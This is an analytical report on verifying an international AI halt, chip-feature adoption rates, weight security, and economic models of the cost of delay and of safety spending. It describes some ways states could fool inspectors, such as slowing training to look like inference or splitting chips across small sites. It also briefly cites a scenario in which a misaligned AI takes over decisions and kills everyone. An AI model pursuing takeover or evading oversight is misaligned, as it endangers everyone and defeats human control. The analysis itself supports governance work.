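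Inspectors could confirm the limit by looking at the cables and watching them with cameras, without seeing any code. But the limit would also block services that produce images or video, unless these ran under separate supervision. It would be much less effective if developers spent most of their training budget on generating text for new models to learn from, since that work is inference, which the limit allows.

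### Why one device gets three grades

Eight months later, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded 35 measures that could support a worldwide halt. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. They rated readiness "High" for measures with no technological hurdles, "Medium" for those that need significant effort before real-world use, and "Low" for those that lack even a working prototype. They rated 15 measures High, 12 Medium and 8 Low.

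Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, used NASA's technology readiness levels (TRLs) to sort 20 hardware mechanisms into those that governments could use now (TRL 7 to 9), those that need engineering but no basic research (TRL 4 to 6), those that need research and development (TRL 2 and 3), and speculative ideas (TRL 1). Where his sources disagreed, he took the more cautious view.

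| Mechanism | November 2024 | July 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | possible at once, given access | High | usable now |
| Locating chips remotely | High, 2–4 years | Low | near-term in software, research needed for secure hardware |
| Hardware that monitors or restricts a chip's use | Medium, 2–5 years | Low | research needed |
| Limiting links between chips | High, 1–2 years | High, as one of several data-centre controls | near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it |

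The rating for remote location fell from "High" to "Low" in eight months, although Scher helped write both assessments. The two assessments graded different things, and no engineering setback explains the drop. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart graded whether a determined government could build the system. In 2025, Scher and his colleagues graded how much of it already existed, and their entry also covered a wider class of secure hardware, some of it much harder to build than a timed reply. Ansari avoids part of this confusion by grading the software and hardware versions separately. He reports an estimate that the software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

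The assessments agree that inspectors could start work now and that tamper-resistant hardware is years away. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because the assessors relied on many of the same engineering papers and Ansari used the 2025 grades as one of his sources.

His main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. These are counters that measure how much computing a chip has done, cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, and off-switches built into the hardware. The counters should need only a small share of a chip's transistors, but they are unproven in practice. One design uses security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each. Ten thousand of them would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add defences against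 attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Even blocks five times as large would use only 2.5 percent of the chip's transistors, so the harder task is to show that the defences work.

For the timing, he relies on Aarne and colleagues, who estimate that development at leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years. It would then take four more years for enough of the world's chips to have the feature, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the secure processor in their table, which would sit beside the AI chip in a case that disables the chip if anyone breaks in. They expect one to three years if technicians add it to existing chips or servers, and two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time these take to spread.

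Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, approached the problem by asking which combination of mechanisms would be enough. They interviewed 18 experts and proposed six layers of verification, each of which, fully built, could confirm compliance without the others:

- security features inside AI chips, which log what the chips do
- taps on the network cables between chips
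- sensors that measure quantities such as power use, combined with re-running part of the declared work
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

A country with several separate ways of catching a violation can begin with whichever is ready first, whereas a system whose parts are all essential has to wait for the least ready one. The three layers that depend on people need little preparation. If each had a 40 percent chance of exposing a secret project (an invented figure), and the three were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. Independence is doubtful here, because all three can fail for the same reason if the project employs only a few loyal people.

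Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They list the remaining tasks, some of which depend on others being finished first. For the layer inside the chip, researchers need a method for checking that a finished chip matches its published design, and a protocol for confirming which program it runs. They also need openly published designs that rival governments can examine. The leading manufacturers can adopt these designs only after that work is done. The network taps need fewer steps, because technicians could attach some versions to existing chips. Someone still has to design the taps, write software that spots undeclared work in the data they collect, and build small computing clusters that both sides can guard. Baker and colleagues also want pilot programmes and teams of hired attackers at every stage, which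 would replace some of the guesses in the earlier grades with test results.

### How quickly a new chip feature spreads

A feature inside the chip protects nobody until enough chips have it. Suppose that the world's total AI computing capacity doubles every d months, and that from some date every new chip carries the feature. After t months, total capacity has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). If owners retire nothing, the old chips still supply what they supplied at the start, so their share has fallen to 1 / 2^(t/d). The share with the feature is

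1 − 2^(−t/d)

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that total capacity tripled in 2025 and expects similar growth in 2026. Tripling in a year means doubling every 7.6 months. At that rate, new chips would supply 67 percent of all capacity after one year (1 − 1/3) and 89 percent after two (1 − 1/9). In more recent Epoch AI data, the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. If additions kept growing at that pace, total capacity would eventually double every nine months too.

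| Doubling time of total capacity | Share after 1 year | Share after 2 years | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 months | 67% | 89% | 25 months |
| 9 months | 60% | 84% | 30 months |
| 24 months | 29% | 50% | 80 months |

The last row matters for pacing because an agreement that restricted chip production would lengthen the doubling time and so slow the spread of the chips that inspectors want. If production stopped completely, the share of those chips would not rise unless owners scrapped old chips or technicians modified them.

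The simple formula can also be adjusted for delays, partial adoption and retirement. Epoch AI considers delays of one or two quarters between the sale of a chip and its first use. With a nine-month doubling time, a one-quarter delay cuts the two-year share from 84 percent to 80 percent, and a two-quarter delay cuts it to 75 percent. Partial adoption has a larger effect. Nvidia's chips supply over 60 percent of AI computing, according to Epoch AI, and Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. If only Nvidia adopted the feature, and 60 percent of new capacity therefore carried it, the two-year share would be about 51 percent and could never pass 60 percent. Retirement of old chips raises the share. If owners had scrapped a fifth of the old capacity after two years and total growth had stayed the same, the share would rise from 84 to 87 percent.

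Aarne and colleagues' four-year figure for deployment therefore looks long for reaching a majority of the world's capacity but reasonable for reaching nearly all of it. With a nine-month doubling time, 97.5 percent of capacity would have the feature after four years. The formula counts only from the point when every new chip has the feature, and reaching that point can take time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips largely displaced the H100 and H200 in a single year. But Epoch AI also found that in earlier hardware cycles, new formats for storing numbers took three to four years to come into wide use.

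Even if most chips have the feature, those without it may still provide a lot of computing. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. If every chip sold after that had the feature and capacity tripled each year, the older chips would make up only 11 percent of total capacity two years later. They would still be enough for 200 of the secret training runs that Scher and Thiergart worry about, each using 100,000 H100s spread over 20 sites. Algorithms are also improving, and at the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and Thiergart cite, a developer could train an equally capable model two years later with about a ninth of the computing.

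This is why they emphasize tracking existing chips now, before owners resell or move them. Outsiders can find many of these chips without any new device. By September 2026, the public tracker described on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing, at 86 sites. Inspectors would have to locate most of the other 56 percent through sales records, declarations or intelligence work.

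### Protecting model weights

Control over chips is of limited use once someone steals a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model on chips that no inspector is watching. Scher and Thiergart therefore include securing weights in the work that must start early. They suggest that keeping the weights in a few guarded data centres may be the only chance to monitor inference.

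Assessors most often use the security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo and colleagues for RAND, a US research institute. The report describes five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-equipped states, and five matching security levels. An attacker in the top class can devote up to $1 billion and the equivalent of up to 1,000 people working for years to a single operation. A developer reaches the highest security level only if it can probably stop most such operations.

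Scher and Thiergart, citing the RAND study, write that protection against the most capable states could take many years. Barnett and colleagues rated the security of model weights "Medium" in July 2025, meaning that significant effort remained. A treaty would raise the standard further, because each side would have to show the other that its security works, including against its own staff. Inspectors can probably confirm that nobody is carrying chips out of a building, but it is much harder to confirm that nobody can copy a file.

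Developers put more effort into security in 2026. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 issues, but that number doesn't establish its security level, because a developer could fix thousands of flaws and still be vulnerable to a patient state that had recruited one of its employees.

Attackers have improved as well. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that once AI systems matched human experts, operations on the scale of 1,000 skilled people would stop being rare. Neither the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026 nor Astra's critical cyber rating shows that an AI system can steal weights from a developer that has reached RAND's highest level. But anyone estimating how long it will take to reach that level has to allow for attackers improving in the meantime.

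### Attackers, factories and inspectors

A feasibility rating can mislead if it assumes cooperation. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power use and network traffic. He rates this as usable now where the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who is trying to hide training. Scher and Thiergart describe how such an owner might make training look like inference. If training typically keeps chips 40 percent busy and inference 20 percent, the owner can slow the training to 20 percent. The run then takes twice as long or needs twice as many chips, which a determined government could accept.

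How secure a device must be depends on who might attack it. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid a licence fee to try software tricks, which current techniques can in principle defend against. Well-funded groups outside government could also measure a chip's power use to extract its secrets. A state can open a chip and rewire it with an ion beam, but it cannot do this to thousands of chips one at a time. He considers a flaw planted during design or manufacture more serious, since it would affect a whole production run. He recommends requiring that tampering leave evidence for inspectors to find, as in nuclear inspections. This standard is easier to meet than making a chip that nobody can break.

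Manufacturing also takes time. Scher and Thiergart thought that making enough sensors for the world's AI chips could take many months or a couple of years, based on their estimate that high-performance chips numbered in the low millions. Capacity has since tripled in a year, so a sensor programme that starts later has more to cover. If rival governments didn't trust existing chip plants and insisted on a new one, construction alone would take three to five years, based on the usual building time given in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Component shortages can delay chip production further.

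Inspecting data centres requires no new technology, but it does require inspectors. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. If five inspectors spent a week at each of them four times a year, the work would occupy about 220 people full-time. An agency of that size would be small, but its staff would need rare technical skills, legal rights of entry and the trust of governments that suspect each other of spying. It could also be far too small, because a government that wanted to cheat could spread its chips over many sites below 10 megawatts. A site with 5,000 H100s uses only about 6 megawatts. Governments may also take years to start inspections that are already technically possible. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on computing figures that developers reported themselves, and that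 none of them had set up an independent technical check.

Political will is the largest omission, and the grades account for it inconsistently. Scher and Thiergart assume it throughout, but their "Low" grade can also mean that a mechanism is politically intractable, so the grade alone doesn't show whether the obstacle is technical or political. Ansari separates the two for remote shutdown of chips, which he rates as technically in need of research and politically speculative. Most countries import their advanced chips, and few would want someone abroad to be able to shut them down.

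Political will also determines when development begins. If governments act only after a disaster, Aarne and colleagues' lead-time estimate implies that a chip feature would arrive five and a half to eight years later. If engineers had already developed the feature, about four years would remain. Prototypes like those the Institute for Progress recommends are meant to provide that head start. The United States and its allies can impose a chip feature today because TSMC, Samsung and Intel make nearly all of the most advanced processors, but if Chinese manufacturers catch up before the feature is ready, no country will be able to impose it without China's consent. Ansari's sources disagree on how soon Chinese manufacturers will catch up. Some expect it to take decades, while others point to chips that already approach recent Western designs.

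## What do economy-wide models of AI say about the price of delay?

Governments' willingness to slow AI down depends partly on how much they think people would lose by waiting for its benefits. That loss depends on how much AI would have added to the economy, so estimating it requires a model of the whole economy.

One of the most detailed economy-wide models of AI is GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Epoch AI released in March 2025. The paper *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the model's equations, and anyone can change the assumptions in an online version. "Endogenous" means that growth results from investment decisions inside the model instead of being assumed.

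### How GATE works

In GATE, investment buys computing power, computing power and better algorithms automate tasks, automation raises output, and some of that output goes back into investment.

The central quantity is effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that the world's AI chips can do in a year, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the operations needed to train a given model, effective compute doubles without any new chips. Each year it changes by

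C × (growth rate of S) − 0.3 × C + I × H × S

where C is effective compute, S is the efficiency of the software, H is the computing that a dollar of hardware buys, and I is the value of the chips added. The 0.3 is the share of chips that wear out or become obsolete each year. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only new purchases.

Research spending R raises software efficiency at the rate

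growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

With the default values (φ = 0.32 and λ = 0.14), doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10 percent. Each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by about 20 percent. The same rule applies to hardware, with its own parameter values.

Factories can't expand overnight, so GATE also includes adjustment costs. If buyers add a fraction x of the existing stock of chips in a year, the default cost per dollar of chips is

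((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x

Expanding the stock of chips by 10 percent in a year costs 1.34 times the ordinary price per chip, expanding it by half costs 3.75 times, and doubling it costs ten times, so catching up after a delay is expensive. Suppose a moratorium stopped chip purchases for a year, and buyers then tried to add in one year what they would have added in two. Ignoring wear and growth in the stock, two annual additions of 50 percent would cost 3.75 times the ordinary price of the whole stock, while a single addition of 100 percent would cost ten times that price.

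These default costs look too high. Capacity tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100s. In GATE, expanding that fast costs at least 18 times the ordinary price. If the ordinary price is $30,000 per H100, the figure Erdil and colleagues use, the 2025 expansion would have cost more than $7 trillion, several times the roughly $1 trillion that companies are on course to spend in 2026.

The next part of GATE calculates what share of tasks AI can automate with a given amount of computing. It ranks all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest, and the size of the largest training run determines how many of them AI can automate, starting with the easiest. The automated share starts at 10 percent. Once training runs pass a threshold, the share rises linearly with the logarithm of their size until it reaches 100 percent at 10^36.5 operations. With the default threshold, each tenfold increase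 in training automates another 15 percent of tasks. Developers can also use more computing per task in place of a larger training run. The most they can use is 100,000 times as much, which has the same effect as making the training run about 300 times larger.

Nobody knows how much training computation full automation would take, or whether any amount would be enough. The default comes from a 2020 estimate based partly on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Users can choose anything from 10^33 to 10^41 operations, a hundred-million-fold range.

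The planner uses some computing for training and the rest to run "digital workers", which are copies of AI systems that each do as much of a task as one person. The number of digital workers is the computing available to run them divided by the computing each one needs, which by default is 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest. GATE assumes that 10^28 operations a year were available in 2025, enough to run ten trillion digital workers on the easiest tasks but only 10,000 on the hardest.

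Finally, GATE combines human and digital labour with capital:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

Y is output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and A is the general level of technology, which stays constant. T is the combined labour on all tasks. It depends on a parameter ρ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. GATE allows only negative values of ρ, which make tasks complement each other, so the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest. Economists call this a Baumol effect. For example, if AI did all of a hospital's paperwork, the hospital would still need nurses.

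The strength of this effect greatly changes how much AI could raise output. The table shows how far output could rise from its level at 10 percent automation, under GATE's production function, if AI labour became unlimited on every automated task and capital stayed fixed. It compares the default ρ of −0.65 with −5, the strongest bottleneck in the suggested range. It also compares GATE's two assumptions about displaced workers, that they move freely to the remaining tasks or that they never move.

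| Share of tasks automated | ρ = −0.65, workers move | ρ = −0.65, workers don't move | ρ = −5, workers move | ρ = −5, workers don't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +51% | +29% | +22% | +3% |
| 50% | +164% | +80% | +58% | +8% |
| 70% | +513% | +200% | +136% | +15% |

As in DICE, an imaginary planner makes decisions for the whole world. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, so some output feeds back into AI development. The planner also divides computing between training and running AI.

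### The 23 percent forecast for 2027

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that with the default settings the planner immediately invests about 20 percent of world output in AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. While AI is automating the economy, growth is roughly 6 to 60 percent a year, or 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent.

The most quoted result is that world output will grow by 23 percent in 2027. The paper's text gives no growth rate for that year, but Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, confirm that 23 percent is the default prediction and consider it "extremely unlikely" to come true. They also report that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks.

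The table above helps to explain how growth gets so high so early. With the default ρ and workers who move freely, going from 10 to 30 percent automation can raise output by 51 percent, or 23 percent a year over two years. The exact match with the full simulation is a coincidence, because there capital also grows and AI labour is limited. But the calculation shows that growth can get this high without any exotic mechanism if AI takes over a fifth of the world's work in about two years and people move smoothly into the rest.

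GATE's forecast for 2027 also assumes that the world invested in AI as the model's planner would. Potlogea and Ho put the planner's optimal spending in 2025 at $25 trillion, about 25 times what companies are on course to spend on chips and data centres in 2026. The world did not invest that much, so the forecast's premise is false even if the model's equations are right.

Epoch AI never offered the number as its own forecast. In the model's documentation, it describes the results as conditional on the assumptions and considers the general patterns much more reliable than the figures. It also warns that some settings produce errors because the program fails to find the planner's best path.

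### The reviews and Epoch AI's reply

Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, called the model "an impressive achievement" and recommended publication. He particularly liked the distinction between software, which improves all existing chips, and hardware, which improves only new ones. His main reservation was that the model keeps ρ fixed. An AI system that helps experienced staff today may replace or supervise them in a few years, so how people and AI complement each other could change during the period GATE covers. He thought this could significantly change the model's predictions.

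Golub also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies. Its planner controls all investment and so needs neither. GATE has an optional setting, the "R&D wedge", for the possibility that developers invest too little because others share in the benefits of their research. Golub replied that developers don't bear all of the harm either, such as losing control of weapons or biological hazards. He concluded that "slowing down development may be socially good".

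Two other economists, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, were harsher about the default scenario. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, both put the chance of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper barely changed their minds. Benzell, who had commented on the model during its development, pointed out that such growth would have to include people who clean houses in India or mine by hand in Africa. He also roughly calculated that, if about 25 percent of work can be done remotely and AI could take it over without new equipment, nearly all of that work would have to be automated within two years for growth that fast.

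Fradkin and Benzell also objected to the settings. Fradkin changed the setting for how early automation begins and found that the jump in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. He thought it suspicious that the results depended so much on a number nobody knows. Benzell entered the most pessimistic values the online version accepts, and growth still reached 10 percent in 2030. He argued that a tool for exploring scenarios should allow for one in which growth doesn't take off.

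Their other complaints imply errors in both directions. GATE assumes a single planner, who never trains the same model twice, whereas competing companies duplicate each other's work. Benzell suggested dividing the training figures by five to account for the five leading developers. While automation is rising, this would lower the share of automated tasks by about 11 percentage points in the default version, though he thought it might delay automation by only a year. GATE also assumes that software can do physical work without anyone building robots. But AI in GATE never invents anything outside computing, which makes the growth estimates too low if AI speeds up science in general.

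Potlogea and Ho answered this kind of criticism in June 2025. They agreed that the default results were too aggressive and tested three changes together: a large R&D wedge, investors who see a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks, and workers who never change tasks. With all three changes, growth was 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, similar to the fastest growth in twentieth-century East Asia. It still passed 30 percent a year around full automation. The first two changes reduced initial investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output.

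They took this as evidence that rapid growth doesn't depend on one convenient assumption. They recommended moderate confidence, and criticised both people who think growth above 30 percent is nearly impossible this century and people who think it nearly certain. They said they couldn't fully explain why real investors spend so much less than the model's planner. Either the world is investing far too little or investors see something the model leaves out.

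The test is weaker than it looks, because automation still eventually reaches 100 percent under all three changes. Once AI can do every task, no human bottleneck remains, and the number of digital workers can grow as fast as the economy can build chips. Rapid growth near that point is therefore close to an assumption of the model. The test is more informative about the middle of the transition, where the table above suggests that a much stronger bottleneck, combined with workers who don't move, would remove most of the gain.

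### What GATE can say about a safety measure

GATE does not include the risk of catastrophe. More computing never causes harm in the model, apart from a distant limit on how much heat the Earth can get rid of, and the planner values only consumption. Since the planner has already chosen the best available path, a rule that forces a different one can't make people better off. GATE can therefore help estimate what a safety measure costs, but it can't show that the measure is worthwhile. Other economists have built models with a chance of catastrophe, in which slowing down can make people better off.

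Even on the cost side, users have few direct controls for regulation. Erdil and colleagues suggest capping the size of training runs or taxing hardware, but the paper's list of adjustable parameters includes neither. A user would have to alter the program or imitate the policy with another setting, such as higher adjustment costs. Erdil and colleagues leave rules that keep AI out of certain occupations, such as judging, to later versions. Benzell proposed adding a control for how quickly computing turns into automation, a process governments could slow with safety checks.

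Some safety measures are still easy to express in GATE's terms. If every AI system in the world, including those in training, had the same 20 percent overhead as OpenAI's monitoring, effective compute would fall by a sixth. GATE's software efficiency initially grows at 70 percent a year, so better algorithms alone would make up the loss in about three months. With an overhead of 1 percent, like that of Anthropic's latest classifiers, they would make it up in about five days. Both are one-off delays, and small compared with a year's pause.

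The delay from a cap on training runs is harder to estimate. While the cap lasted, the planner could keep buying chips and improving algorithms, and could use the spare computing power to run more digital workers. Once it ended, training could resume with far more computing power than before. A one-year cap would therefore probably delay automation by less than a year. Anyone estimating the cost of a rule first has to estimate how long it would delay the benefits.

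### What a one-year delay would cost

At the other extreme from GATE, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2 percent to US output over ten years, or less than 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year, as Potlogea and Ho report. The two forecasts cover different areas and periods, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap. Acemoglu expects a modest, one-time improvement, whereas in GATE each improvement funds the next.

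Two simple cases show what this means for delay. Both are illustrations that ignore discounting and any risk from AI.

In the first case, AI permanently raises output by 2 percent. If the gain arrives all at once, a year's delay costs 2 percent of one year's output, and after that the economy is where it would have been. The total is the same if the gain is gradual. If AI raises output by a further 0.2 percent each year for ten years, the delayed economy is 0.2 percent behind in each of those years, which adds up to 2 percent of one year's output. For a world economy of $110 trillion, the starting value in GATE, that is $2.2 trillion.

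In the second case, AI makes output grow by 30 percent a year, and without it output stays flat. A year's delay puts the economy a year behind, so output in every later year is 1/1.3 of what it would have been, a loss of about 23 percent. After five years, output is $408 trillion without the delay and $314 trillion with it. That year's loss is $94 trillion, and the annual loss grows by 30 percent a year.

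If the economy grew at its usual 3 percent during the year of delay, the loss would be somewhat smaller. The same calculation works for other growth rates.

| Annual growth with AI | Loss in every later year if output is flat during the delay | Loss if output grows 3% during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| 12% | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| 23% | 18.7% | 16.3% |
| 30% | 23.1% | 20.8% |

Discounting narrows the gap between the two cases but leaves it very wide. GATE's planner discounts the future by 5 percent a year, on top of the discount for growth. With this discounting, a year's delay costs the equivalent of about one and a half years of consumption at the starting level in the second case, and at most a fiftieth of a year's consumption in the first.

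The permanent loss also depends on growth never slowing. If AI-driven growth eventually reached a ceiling, for example because of limits on energy or land, the delayed economy would catch up and the total loss would be finite, though still very large.

By the same arithmetic, Amodei's proposed waiting period would cost 0.6 to 0.8 percent of a single year's output in the first case and 7 to 10 percent of output in every later year in the second. This assumes that it would delay all of AI's economic benefits by three and a half to five months, Lifland's median estimate for white-collar automation. The results differ only because the two cases assume different growth.

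A government that expects Acemoglu's 2 percent gain would lose little output by waiting several years, so even a small danger from AI could justify the delay. One that expects 30 percent growth would need a much stronger reason to wait. It may have one, because AI that can do most of the world's work is likely to be more dangerous than AI that adds 2 percent to output. Anyone who cites the high growth figure to argue against delay should therefore assume equally powerful AI when estimating the risk.

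## How much spending on safety do long-run models justify?

Unlike GATE, some long-run models include a chance of extinction, and economists use them to estimate how much income a society should give up to reduce it. Their answers range from none to nearly all, depending on how they value a life and what they assume about how quickly the benefit of extra income falls as people get richer and how much spending reduces the risk.

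### Ten million dollars times 1 percent

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with a rough calculation that values a life at the usual $10 million and assumes a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone. Avoiding that risk is then worth $100,000 to each person. This is more than a year's output per person in the United States, about $85,000, but it pays for the remaining decades of a life. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 5 percent of income. The calculation counts only people alive today.

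Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent in the pandemic and lost nearly 4 percent of output, mostly by cutting back on economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 percent to be the right amount. The comparison also doesn't give a price for safety, because the 0.3 percent died despite the precautions, and one would need to know how many more would have died without them.

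The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so Jones builds a model in which spending removes only part of it.

### Choosing between consumption and safety

In the model, people divide their income y between consumption c and safety spending x for a period of ten years. At the end of the period a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and the survivors go on to enjoy the rest of their lives. People choose x to maximise

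u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where u(c) is the benefit from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the value of life afterwards and β discounts it. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar consumed. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure. He values the rest of an average American's life at 180 times annual consumption, so multiplying a 1 percent risk by the elasticity and this value gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

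For the full results he needs to know how the risk responds to any amount of spending, so he assumes the form

δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φe^(−ax))

Jones sets δ₀, the risk without any safety spending, at 1 percent. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of that risk, one half in the baseline. The parameter a determines how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. In the baseline, Jones sets it so that devoting the country's entire output to safety for one year would eliminate half of the removable risk.

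| Scenario | Share of output spent each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| At most a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
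| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best amount to spend on safety can fall when spending becomes more effective. If spending a full year's output on safety would remove 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent, the best share of output to spend falls from 15.8 to 12.5 percent, because people get most of the available safety for less.

Jones then ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn values, including an initial risk from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output. In 65 percent of the runs, the best choice was to spend at least 1 percent a year, even with no weight on future generations. In 33 percent, it was to spend nothing, because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, put 1 percent of US output at more than $310 billion a year.

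### A mismatch between years and decades

These shares are hard to reconcile with the short calculation. In the baseline, people give up 15.8 percent of their income for ten years, which is about 1.6 years' income, or $134,000 each. The risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but values a life at 180 single years of consumption (about 120 after discounting and subtracting the decade that passes first). He uses both in the same equation without converting years to decades, which makes a life worth ten times as much as he intended. After the conversion, the first dollar spent on safety in the baseline returns about 42 cents of benefit, so the best choice is to spend nothing. His own definition of effectiveness leads to the same answer. Spending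 a whole year's output removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is half of the risk that can be removed. That reduction is worth $25,000 per person but costs $85,000.

A rough recalculation suggests that some spending is justified in about 15 percent of the simulations, rather than two-thirds. The finding that spending at least 1 percent of output is justified in most cases therefore doesn't hold for risks between 0 and 2 percent, unless spending is more effective than Jones assumes or future generations are given a lot of weight.

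The published shares may still hold for larger risks. In the ten-year model the risk and the value of life matter only through their product, so each published share is correct for a risk ten times as high. A 5 percent risk then justifies spending 8.3 percent of output a year, and a 10 percent risk justifies 15.8 percent. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, although the risk in his model arrives within about a decade. Even with a total risk of 1 percent, spending 1.4 percent of output a year would be justified if spending were effective enough that a full year's output would remove 90 percent of the removable risk.

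### When the growth carries the risk

In a paper from 2024, Jones had asked a different question: how long should people use an AI that makes them richer but might kill them, if money can't make it safer? Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, puts both papers into one framework. In the earlier one, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, and each year of use carries a hazard δ. People should stop when

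value of a year of life / annual consumption = g / δ

Another year of using AI raises consumption by a fraction g but carries a probability δ of losing everything, so it becomes less worthwhile as the value of life rises relative to consumption. If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, people should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. Lashkari puts the value of a year of life today at about $250,000, or six times annual consumption.

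How soon the ratio rises from six to ten depends on risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value (it is 1.45 in DICE). If it is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, and people use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If it is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the last. People then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have accepted a 4.4 percent chance of extinction.

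Jones also found that people should accept much larger risks if AI cures diseases. Longer lives don't lose their value as people get richer, so risk aversion gives people less reason to avoid those risks.

The two papers address different questions, and a government could use both. The 2024 model compares the benefits of AI with a danger that nobody can reduce. The 2025 model assumes that AI will arrive anyway and estimates only how much to spend on making it safer.

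### A planner who would pay 10 percent forever

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, combine the two questions. They imagine an AI that can do all economically valuable work and takes over the important decisions. It may be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human wellbeing, in which case everyone dies at once. Or its goals may be good at first but impossible to correct when circumstances change, in which case everyone dies later. The overall chance of disaster is

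p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance that such an AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that it is misaligned and p₄ that a well-aligned AI can't be corrected. If each is 50 percent, the total is 19 percent.

Their planner compares growth of 30 percent a year under such an AI with 1.75 percent without it. The second column below gives the highest chance of immediate extinction the planner would accept for the faster growth, assuming an impatience rate of 3 percent a year.

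| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, as published | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | about 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | about 47,000 | 8% |

Based on the published figures, Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion, which they put above 1, would reject the AI unless it was almost completely safe. Much of this result comes from how they value being alive. They treat death as equivalent to living at a minimum level of consumption, which they set to 1. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If the 47,000 is in dollars a year, the minimum is one dollar a year. With risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth 430 years of consumption, far more than people's observed choices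 suggest. Jones avoids this by adding a constant to the benefit from consumption and choosing it to match the 10 million dollars.

The last column repeats the calculation with Lashkari's ratio of six. Higher risk aversion still makes the planner far more cautious, but the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 2 is about 8 percent rather than a thousandth of a percent.

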